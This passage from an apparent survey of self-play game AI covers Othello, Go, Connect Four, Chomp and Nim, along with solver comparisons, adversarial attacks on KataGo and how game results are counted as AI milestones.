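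The experiments ran on one machine with four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti gaming GPUs. Each iteration of AlphaZero training with 200 simulations per move took 378.5 seconds, so the full run of 300 iterations took about 31.5 hours, or 126 GPU-hours. That is roughly a quarter of what Braun's chess program needed. At 60 moves per game, the run used 7.2 billion simulations, nine times OLIVAW's total.

### Learning the rules as well as the game

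AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move. DeepMind's later program MuZero uses three networks instead. A representation network turns the current board into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state, along with any reward. A prediction network gives a policy and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies the dynamics network five times, and errors can build up with each step.

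With 200 simulations per move, AlphaZero and MuZero became about equally strong at nine-by-nine Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger at Othello. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because an Othello move can flip discs all over the board, which makes the next position harder to predict than in Go.

They did not report how accurately MuZero predicted Othello positions, so this explanation is untested, but it is plausible for such a small network. Information moves one square per convolutional layer, and three residual blocks have six layers, which is only just enough for information to travel from h1 to b1. It must travel that far when White, with a disc on h1, plays a1 and flips everything in between. A larger dynamics network might predict positions more accurately.

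### Two simulations instead of 200

Search took up most of those 31.5 hours. Cutting the number of simulations is risky, because AlphaZero can learn to avoid a good move that its search never tried. Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant from 2022, chooses moves in a way that makes even a tiny search useful.

For each legal move, the program takes the logarithm of the policy's probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the move with the highest sum is equivalent to sampling a move from the policy. The program searches only the few moves with the highest sums. It then adds a bonus to each sum that grows with the value the search found, and plays the move with the highest total.

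If move A had the highest sum before the search but move B has the highest total after it, B must have a higher value than A, because it started behind. So if the program's values are correct, it plays either the move it would have drawn from its old policy or a better one.

Larger searches eliminate candidate moves in rounds. With 16 simulations and four candidates, the program tries each candidate twice, drops the worse two, and gives the others four more simulations each. With only two simulations, it evaluates two moves once each. Their visit shares are then equal and would be useless as a training target, so the program calculates a target from the values instead, using the network's estimate for moves it hasn't tried.

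| Training method | Simulations per move | Time per iteration | Time for 600,000 games | Games in about 31.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 200 | 378.5 s | 31.5 hours | 600,000 |
| Gumbel AlphaZero | 16 | 40.6 s | 3.4 hours | 5.6 million |
| Gumbel AlphaZero | 2 | 23.3 s | 1.9 hours | 9.7 million |

After 600,000 games each, the program trained with 200 simulations was the strongest. When Wu and colleagues gave all three programs the same training time, both Gumbel versions were slightly ahead for the first five hours. By the end, the one with two simulations was level with the one with 200, and the one with 16 was slightly behind. Each setting had only one trained network, so the small gap between two and 16 simulations could be chance. The tie between two and 200 matters more, because it means that in Othello, 16 times as many games made up for a search a hundredth of the size.

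Cutting the search further would save very little time. Judging by the difference between the two Gumbel versions, tasks other than simulation, such as updating the network, took about 20 of the 23 seconds in the shortest iteration.

Wu and colleagues also tried distributing the same total search budget unevenly across training. Their "progressive simulation" used two or three simulations per move for the first 220 iterations and gradually raised this to 200 for the last ten, averaging 16. For about the first nine-tenths of training, the resulting Othello program was weaker than one that used 16 simulations throughout. But it gained 276 Elo points in the last sixth of the run, which corresponds to scoring about 83 per cent against its earlier version, and finished stronger. Searching with a barely trained network can even make decisions worse, so it makes sense to save the budget for later,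 as OLIVAW's developers had already chosen to do.

All these programs used 400 simulations per move in the test games, whatever search they trained with. The experiments therefore show that a program can learn Othello with very little search, but not whether it can play well with that little.

### Learning values without a search tree

Boige and colleagues went a step further in September 2026 and removed tree search from training altogether. Their method, approximate value iteration, trains a network to estimate values and has no policy. For each position *s* in a self-play game, the training target is

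target(*s*) = max over legal moves of −*V*(position after the move),

where *V* is the network's current estimate for the player to move, who is the opponent once the move is made. If a move ends the game, the program uses the real result instead of an estimate. (The full formula also allows for a discount on distant results.)

Suppose a player has three legal moves, and the network values the resulting positions at +0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 for the opponent. Those positions are worth −0.1, +0.2 and +0.5 to the player, so the target is +0.5. If the network valued the original position at +0.3, training raises that estimate.

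To explore, the program plays a random move 15 per cent of the time in Othello, or about nine times in a 60-move game. If it learned from final results, those moves would make many of its labels unreliable. They don't here, because the target is always calculated as if the program plays the best move, even when it plays another.

Boige and colleagues saw no breakdown in 20 training runs on each of two games, although there was good reason to expect one. The method combines a neural network, targets based on the network's own estimates, and training on moves the program wouldn't normally choose. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad" because it can make the estimates grow without limit. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates also tends to pick one that is too high. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that the alternating turns help, because a value that is too high for one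 player makes the position before it look too low for the opponent, so the errors may partly cancel out.

The two games were Connect Four and Hex on a seven-by-seven board. In Hex, players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides, and there are no draws. Boige and colleagues also trained AlphaZero on both games, with the same type of network and number of training examples. They then played the two programs against each other, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. The new program looked only one move ahead, while AlphaZero used 512 simulations.

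| | Connect Four | Hex (7×7) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of value iteration | −0.09 ± 0.04 | +0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Equivalent share of the points | 45.5% | 69% |
| Network evaluations per move, value iteration | at most 7 | at most 49 |
| Approximate training time, value iteration | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Approximate training time, AlphaZero | 2 days | 4 days |

AlphaZero was slightly better than value iteration at Connect Four and much worse at Hex. Value iteration also learned more accurate values in both games, even when AlphaZero trained with its largest search. The training times are only a rough guide, because the runs used different machines.

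This version of AlphaZero may have been weak, because it used a plain network without the convolutional layers that helped DeepMind so much. Boige and colleagues checked their Connect Four program against AlphaZero.jl, an independent program that has such layers, and found that the two played at about the same level. They had no similar check for Hex, where their method's advantage was largest.

For Othello they used the MiniZero network that Wu and colleagues had released, which used 200 simulations per move in both training and the matches. Their own network also had three residual blocks. They played all 54 positions that can arise after three moves, once from each side, and repeated this with five separately trained networks. The new program, looking one move ahead, improved steadily but remained weaker than MiniZero. They then used the new network's values in MiniZero's search, keeping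 MiniZero's policy and 200 simulations, and this hybrid beat the original MiniZero.

The new network trained on about 1.3 billion examples, counting repeats, compared with 61 million for MiniZero, but it evaluated only about ten positions per move during self-play instead of 200. Boige and colleagues measure computation by counting each training example as three network evaluations. By that measure, both runs used roughly the same amount, a little over seven billion evaluations by a rough calculation. So value iteration seems to have got better values from similar computation by using more of it for training and less for search.

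The hybrid isn't a practical player because it has to run two networks for every position, but it helps explain why the one-move player lost. That player's values were good enough to improve a strong opponent, but it had no way to look further ahead along promising lines.

Value learning can also scale to larger games. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero on full-size Go for five months with seven GPUs and no search during training. It reached about the level of the original AlphaGo. QZero's estimates were useless at first, so Liu and Wang first trained it on the final results of games and only later let it learn from its own estimates. The training took about 25,000 GPU-hours, some 200 times as many as MiniZero's Othello run.

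### Saving the search for the match

The pattern-table player that Scheiermann and Konen built in 2022 worked on the same principle. It learned without search and used MCTS only in matches, where it beat Edax at search depths up to 7. It had no policy network, so it turned the values of the possible next positions into probabilities to guide the search.

The search alone played no better than the tables alone. It lost to Edax at depth 2 when it evaluated positions with random playouts instead of the tables. The combined player took about 1.3 seconds per move. Scheiermann and Konen estimated that training a single program with the same search would have taken about six months, so using search only during matches is clearly more practical for someone with one ordinary computer.

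The claim about depth 7 needs some caution. It is based on 40 games at each depth, with 20 separately trained programs each playing Edax once as each colour. Chance can easily move a 40-game result between equal players by 15 percentage points. The program also did worse against depths 5 and 6 than against depth 7, which Scheiermann and Konen could not fully explain. Above depth 7, it often lost in the final moves, when Edax left it without a legal move and played two or more times in a row.

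### Minimax in place of Monte Carlo search

Quentin Cohen-Solal, of Université Paris-Dauphine, kept search in training but used a different type. His method, Descent, first appeared in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) and is now part of the program Athénan. Like value iteration, it learns values but no policy.

During training, Descent follows the line of play in which each side makes the move that currently looks best, to the end of the game. It then passes the result back up the line, giving each position the value of its best next move, as in classical minimax search, rather than an average, as in MCTS. If another line now looks better, Descent follows that one next, and it repeats this until its time runs out.

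Descent turns each position its search has expanded into a training example, whereas AlphaZero keeps only one per move. According to *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023), this is why Descent gets much more training data from the same number of games. Othello suits the method well because no line of play can last much more than 60 moves.

In *Minimax Strikes Back*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2020) tested Descent against Polygames, a reimplementation of AlphaZero that Cazenave had helped write. They trained each on Othello for six days with one GPU. Descent won all 400 games, even with the network it had after one day of training.

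They then played a much stronger Polygames network, which had come second in a Taiwanese tournament. Its training had used 100 to 300 GPUs for five to seven days, or between 12,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours. Descent trained for 30 days on about a quarter of one GPU, which is 180 GPU-hours. These are its results over 600 games for each row:

| Descent's training | Thinking time per move | Wins | Draws | Losses |
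|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.5 s | 65% | 1% | 34% |
| 5 days | 5 s | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| 30 days | 1.5 s | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 30 days | 5 s | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 30 days | 15 s | 71% | 17% | 12% |

The last three rows suggest that Polygames gained more from extra thinking time than Descent did, although Polygames was still well behind at 15 seconds.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also tried different searches with the same Descent network. At 1.5 seconds per move, their version of minimax beat Polygames 97 per cent of the time, ordinary alpha-beta search did so 92 per cent of the time, and the best version of MCTS 75 per cent. This seems to count against the idea that MCTS suits neural networks because averaging smooths out their mistakes. But the test wasn't quite fair to MCTS, which had no policy to guide it and used a network that had learned from minimax values.

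### How efficient is Athénan?

Cohen-Solal (2025), in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, states that Athénan is "much more efficient than AlphaZero". For Othello, this claim is based on earlier matches against Polygames. His 2025 experiment compared search algorithms on 22 games but left out AlphaZero's search, which needs a policy that Athénan's networks don't provide.

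The result against the tournament network is impressive, but the 400–0 score is less informative because Polygames used mostly default settings and probably learned very little from six days on one GPU. Wu and colleagues' run suggests that AlphaZero's method can learn Othello on such hardware. It took 126 GPU-hours, slightly less than Polygames' 144, on an older type of GPU.

Descent also had more information to learn from, because it trained on the final margin in discs, from −64 to +64, while Polygames trained only on whether it had won, drawn or lost. The margin is part of the rules, so this is still zero-knowledge learning. But any program could train on the margin, so some of Descent's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from minimax.

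MiniZero would be a better opponent for testing the claim. At the 2025 Computer Olympiad, an annual tournament for game programs, MiniZero used Gumbel AlphaZero and met Athénan in ten different games, none of them Othello. Athénan won eight and MiniZero won two, according to Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *The 2025 Computer Olympiad*. This is good evidence that Athénan is a strong general method, though the medals don't reflect how much computing each team used.

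Athénan's record on the standard Othello board is more mixed. *Descent wins five gold medals at the Computer Olympiad* reports that in 2020 it won both games against Polygames, lost both to Maverick, and took silver. Prairie Institute's *11 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad 2021!* (2021) lists Othello among Athénan's victories the next year but doesn't give the board size. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's *ATHÉNAN Wins Sixteen Gold Medals at the Computer Olympiad* (2023) reports that it won only bronze in 2023, against Maverick, MiniZero and two other programs. The official Computer Olympiad results for 2024 show only one entrant for standard Othello, so there was no contest.

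Athénan has done better on a ten-by-ten board, where it won gold in 2020 and 2023. It had less competition there, with one rival in 2023 instead of four. In 2020 each pair of programs played only two games, so a single medal is weak evidence of which program is stronger. Still, the losses to Maverick show that Descent was not the best Othello program, despite its large victory over Polygames.

### No direct proof of superhuman play

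In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) count 57 Olympiad gold medals for Athénan and describe it as superhuman across a wide range of board games. For Othello, that is an inference, because no program that learned the game from the rules alone has beaten the best human players over enough games to show it directly.

The usual argument that a program is superhuman relies on its results against conventional engines, the best of which *Learning to Play* describes as much stronger than any human player. The studies of newer self-taught programs used other opponents. Wu and colleagues tested MiniZero against a partly trained version of MuZero, Boige and colleagues tested their network against MiniZero, and Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested Descent against Polygames. None of these studies reports a match with Edax or with a strong human.

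MiniZero's Elo ratings don't show how strong it is at Othello in absolute terms, because they are relative to a half-trained opponent, and no one has published a match that would show how good that opponent was. A few hundred games between MiniZero and Edax at several search depths would be enough to connect those ratings to a known standard.

The best published result against such a yardstick still seems to be OLIVAW's narrow loss to Edax at depth 10, which Norelli reports. Newer methods use their hardware much better, so this result makes superhuman play very likely with more training, but doesn't demonstrate it. Edax is also no longer the strongest opponent available. In Egaroucid's own benchmark, which starts from many nearly even openings, Egaroucid was stronger than Edax 4.4 under every condition tested.

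*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides direct evidence of a self-play program's strength against humans in another game. The program joined the public rankings of Generals.io, an online strategy game, and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It came first in all ten weekly standings over that period and was significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans. An Othello program could be tested the same way on OthelloQuest, where OLIVAW played its anonymous five-minute games, although a convincing test would also need slower games against the leading players.

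## Superhuman programs tested against perfect play and hostile opponents

Checking whether a superhuman program also plays perfectly requires knowing the theoretical result of each position. Nobody knew the result for Othello's starting position until October 2023, when Takizawa proved that the game is a draw, as human experts had expected.

### How Takizawa solved Othello

A proof that Black can at least draw needs only one good move for Black in each position, but it must cover every possible reply by White. A matching proof does the same for White. With ten legal moves per turn, there are 10 billion possible sequences of ten moves, but each proof has to follow only 100,000 (10⁵) of them, because it considers just one move at each of one side's five turns.

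Takizawa first listed every position that can arise with 50 squares empty. There were 2,958,551 with at least one legal move, counting rotations and reflections of a position as one. Edax, the conventional program used as a benchmark for OLIVAW, estimated the result of each, spending ten seconds per position and longer on those that looked nearly even. Takizawa then used these estimates to pick 2,587 positions that would together prove a draw if their estimated results were all correct.

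The same procedure led from those positions to others with 36 empty squares, which a modified version of Edax searched to the end of the game. If an exact result contradicted an estimate, Takizawa's software identified the further positions needed for the proof. The process finished after 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares. Edax's searches visited about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total, at most one in seven billion of Othello's legal positions.

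A bad estimate from Edax made the calculation longer by adding positions to search, but it could not change the result, which depends entirely on the exact searches. Takizawa thinks a hardware error that would overturn the draw is extremely unlikely, since most of the machines had error-correcting memory, and has published the software so that others can repeat any part of the calculation.

Edax examined about 12 million positions a second for each gigahertz of processor speed. At that rate, the whole calculation would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years. Takizawa ran it on a supercomputer owned by Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, mostly during working hours that employees can spend on their own ideas.

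### Why Othello still has no quick perfect solver

This is a weak solution, meaning that the result of the starting position is known and a program can achieve it against any opponent. A strong solution would give the result of every position that can arise. Takizawa's program looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then Edax calculates the rest. Takizawa proved that the program wins after many early mistakes by its opponent, but it may miss other wins because the proof required only a draw.

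Connect Four's solver is almost instant, but solving an average Othello position with 36 empty squares meant visiting about a billion positions, which took 28 seconds on a 3 GHz core. The starting position has 24 more empty squares and took 1.5 billion times as much work, so each additional empty square multiplied the work by about 2.4. At this rate, one core would need about two days to solve a position with 46 empty squares that isn't in the table, and about ten weeks for one with 50. These are rough averages, but solving times this long make it impractical to check every opening move a learned program plays.

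Some positions also take much longer to solve than average. Takizawa found that much of the work went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead. Edax's evaluation may be badly wrong about positions that rarely occur in real games, which would lead the search to try the wrong moves first. Skipping these positions would have saved a lot of time, but the result would no longer have been a proof. To make the solver faster, Takizawa suggests storing more opening positions or retraining the evaluation.

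The problem disappears in the endgame, which conventional programs calculate exactly, so a tester could already measure a learned program's mistakes there.

### AlphaZero compared with perfect solvers

In smaller games a solver can check every move. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. They also trained a version with an extra term in the loss:

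loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × solver loss.

The solver loss is smallest when the network gives nearly all its probability to the moves that the perfect solver rates best, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The games, the search and the other training targets stayed the same. Each version was trained three times, and the checks covered 60 self-play games and a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

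| Game | Training | Moves that matched the solver | Games with no mismatch | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | AlphaZero | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | AlphaZero | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
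| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

In Connect Four, the ordinary AlphaZero program first departed from the solver's choices at about the second move on average. Training on the solver's moves delayed the first mismatch to about the sixth move, but every game still had at least one.

The match rate is a stricter test than perfect play because the Connect Four solver prefers quick wins and slow losses, so a slower winning move counts as a mismatch. The program also made real mistakes. In 117 of the 814 positions where the player to move would lose under perfect play, that player went on to win because the opponent made a mistake. AlphaZero's training then labels a lost position as a win. Kong and colleagues think that such labels, and search targets that keep changing as the network changes, are a plausible reason why AlphaZero doesn't reach perfect play. They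 did not vary the amount of search or the network's design, so either may also have contributed.

The experiments measured agreement with a solver, not results against people, so they don't show how far a superhuman program typically is from perfect play. They do show that AlphaZero's method can level off well short of it, even in a game with only 10¹² positions. Boige and colleagues' value-learning program had also fallen just short of perfect play in Connect Four.

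Training on a solver's moves is no longer zero-knowledge learning, and it requires a solver fast enough to label many positions. For Othello, this is practical only late in the game.

### Chomp and Nim

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares whose upper left square is poisoned. Players take turns picking any remaining square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square loses. Chomp is an impartial game because both players always have the same moves available.

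The simplest impartial game to analyse is Nim. Players start with several heaps of counters and take turns removing one or more from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and combine them with the exclusive-or operation (XOR), which gives 1 for each column with an odd number of 1s and 0 for each column with an even number. Here it is for heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

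| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 010, or 2. The player to move wins whenever the result isn't zero, by making it zero. Here that means changing only the twos column. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 does this, since 1, 4 and 5 are 001, 100 and 101, which have an even number of 1s in every column. The same change would turn the heap of 4 into 6 or the heap of 5 into 7, but players can't add counters, so only one of the 12 legal moves wins.

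Any reply changes only one heap, so it makes at least one column odd again. If the opponent takes the whole heap of 5, leaving 1 and 4, the player reduces the heap of 4 to 1. The opponent then has to take one of the two remaining counters, and the player takes the other.

By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in an impartial game behaves like a single Nim heap, whose size is called the position's Grundy number. This is the smallest non-negative integer that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. On a 2×2 Chomp board, the three moves that avoid the poisoned square lead to positions with Grundy numbers 0, 1 and 1, so the board's Grundy number is 2. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its Grundy number is 0.

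The first player has a simple way to win Chomp on a square board, which is to start by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves only the top row and the left column. On a 9×9 board, each has eight squares besides the corner, so they act as two Nim heaps of 8, with an XOR of zero. The first player then answers each move in the row or column by taking the same number of squares from the other. On a 9×10 board, the same opening leaves heaps of 8 and 9, and the opponent can win by shortening the longer one to match.

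This probably explains a difference in the results of Kong and colleagues. In sample games, ordinary AlphaZero found the solver's move on every winning turn on the 9×9 and 10×10 boards, but on the 9×10 and 10×11 boards it got the first move wrong in all 60 games. Giving the network the three latest boards instead of one, as had been proposed for Nim, did not help.

### Why networks find the exclusive-or rule hard

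A program can calculate an XOR almost instantly, but a neural network has trouble learning it from examples. Part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning in chess or Go, but usually gives none in Nim. A player who sees heaps of 3 and 4 but not the third heap is losing if the hidden heap has 7 counters and winning if it has any other number. Zhou and Riis (2022) explain in *Impartial Games* that covering even a small part of the position can make it impossible to evaluate. A network usually improves by finding a rough clue and refining it, and Nim has few such clues.

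Wrong labels from early self-play games add to the problem. Zhou and Riis cite earlier experiments in which a network learning to predict whether a string has an odd number of 1s did no better than guessing when a modest share of the labels were wrong.

An AlphaZero-style program trained on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps held 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth held 11 and the seventh 13. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions. With five heaps, the network's most probable move was correct far more often than a random choice. With seven, it was hardly better than random, although the program used 100 simulations per move instead of 50. The seven-heap program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions also stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

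Zhou and Riis also report that the value network correctly identified the winner 90 per cent of the time with five heaps, just over 60 per cent with six and about 50 per cent with seven. These figures are hard to interpret, and the move choices are better evidence of the difficulty. In the five-heap game, for any sizes of the four smaller heaps, only one of the ten possible sizes of the largest gives an XOR of zero. Nine positions in ten are therefore wins for the player to move, and a network that always predicted a win would also score 90 per cent.

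Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position and an expert if it finds the best move in any position. In a Nim game with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, a program can become a champion by memorising the opening move, without learning to count heaps. Similarly, the Chomp program trained with a solver's help made no mistakes in 60 games from the start on the 10×11 board, but chose a wrong move in six of 35 random positions.

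Search often compensates for a network's errors. Zhou and Riis describe a chess position built to imitate Nim, in which the network of the self-taught program Leela Chess Zero gave a losing move a probability of 50 per cent and the winning move 21 per cent. The program's search corrected this error after examining a few positions. But in a position from a game against Stockfish, the program missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. An alpha-beta search would typically find that checkmate almost at once.

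In Othello, Black and White usually have different legal moves and each disc belongs to one side, so it isn't an impartial game. A player who holds three corners is probably ahead, whatever the rest of the board looks like, so a network can start with a crude estimate and improve it. Parity, which concerns who moves last in a region, is only one advantage among several, and it matters most late in the game, when a program can calculate the result exactly.

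### Trained opponents that beat KataGo

Checking a program against a solver reveals its mistakes in these small games. Go has no solver, but an opponent can search for a program's mistakes by playing against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used this approach on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in the AlphaZero style, and its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU.

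Researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat one particular opponent. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply, so it looked for moves that would work against KataGo rather than against a good player. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

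The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9 per cent of games after only 20 GPU-days of training. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, which exposed a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

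| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move is already much stronger than the best humans. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence, since ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 simulations per move and was trained with 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo.

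The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single scale of strength can describe all these results.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring himself. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used rings to beat several other leading Go programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

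The flaw probably survived because self-play rarely exposes a mistake that both sides share, and capturing a ring takes many consecutive moves that both evaluate as pointless.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary eventually lost all 50 games to a version of KataGo trained this way and using only 32 simulations. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations, still by building rings but in a slightly different way.

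Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they repeated a cycle nine times, training a KataGo network against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved network. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each finished program.

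| Defended program | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. The two results for the arms race come from different adversaries. The one that won 81 per cent of games was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, but it won only 4 per cent when the program used 4,096 simulations. The defences increase the computation needed for an attack.

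All the adversaries in the table used rings, which differed in size and in the shape of the stones inside. These differences matter little to a human defender, but the networks evidently learned to recognise the particular rings they had seen rather than rings in general. A separate adversary used no ring. It beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones for no reason and then exploiting a rule against repeating positions.

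Tseng and colleagues found that blocking a known attack takes little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. They suggest generating attacks faster, training against a varied population of opponents, or using a program that keeps learning while people attack it.

The vision transformer was a test of Wu's suggestion that the weakness arises because convolutional networks learn a local rule for group safety that fails on large rings. The transformer had the same weakness, although it had trained only on its own games and won two out of three games against professionals. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play.

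However, self-play can't be the whole explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong humans. They then had the original adversary play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The ordinary convolutional network lost 70 per cent of these games, even though it had never learned from self-play. Human games may contain too few large rings. The other network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost 24 per cent.

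That is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested had also done well against the original adversary. In 2026 KataGo adopted transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Those results concern ordinary play. Only a newly trained adversary would show whether the networks also withstand attack.

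### A human champion with two extra stones

KataGo can also lose to ordinary good play if its opponent starts far enough ahead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The handicap is worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin chose two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and three stones would have favoured him.

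In a two-stone handicap match against KataGo, Shin resigned the first game, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours for the opening game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Three games are too few to establish the right handicap, and Shin wasn't confident of winning consistently with two stones. Shin noticed that KataGo takes no desperate risks when behind. A program that chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong will tend not to set traps, so the result may understate its advantage over humans in even games.

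The match confirms that KataGo meets the traditional standard of superhuman strength, since even the player who beat it expected to lose without a handicap. The ring attacks show that it fails the standard of withstanding an opponent who looks for weaknesses. They also prove that it doesn't play perfectly, because it loses positions that a competent amateur would win. Its victories over other programs, the remaining standard, had not revealed these flaws.

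The Connect Four, Chomp and Nim experiments concern only perfect play. Takizawa's proof also guarantees that no hostile opponent can beat one Othello program from the starting position. That guarantee comes from exhaustive calculation, and learned programs such as OLIVAW and MiniZero have no such guarantee. A tester could look for weaknesses in a learned program by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. If this took the same share of the original training compute as it did for KataGo, an attack on MiniZero's Othello network would need about 18 GPU-hours.

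## Forecasters and milestone lists count game results as AI progress

People who keep lists of AI achievements have usually counted a win over a champion as a milestone without waiting to learn the winner's weaknesses. The standard lists included AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol long before anyone found that a ring of stones could defeat later Go programs. Self-taught Othello is harder to place on such lists because a program using other methods had already beaten the champion in 1997.

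### Why games made good yardsticks

Epstein (1999) points out in *Game Playing* that playing to win under unambiguous rules is a well-defined problem. In Othello, for example, counting the discs determines the winner. Most things people want from computers are not well defined. Somebody has to judge whether a translation is good, and Eckersley and Nasser (2017), who collected AI results in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, note that human judging is expensive and hard to replicate.

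The top of the human range is also easy to find in games such as chess and Othello, because thousands of people have spent years competing and the best become champions. Tasks such as summarising documents have no world champions. Programs can also play a game repeatedly at almost no cost, which makes it cheap to train them and measure their performance precisely.

The comparison with a champion is still incomplete. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that no contest between a human and a program can be completely fair. Murakami and Logistello had the same two hours on the clock, but Logistello examined 160,000 positions a second.

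In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) proposed adjusting every milestone for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors, although Facebook's program used 64 GPUs. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between a good amateur and a professional. On 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo may have been no stronger than the newest version of its rival Zen, so the date of a milestone depends partly on when someone decides to fund the attempt.

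In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace studied game playing and five other fields, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much improvement as better hardware. If the two contributions simply add up, hardware accounts for between half and two-thirds of the total improvement.

### Othello on the lists

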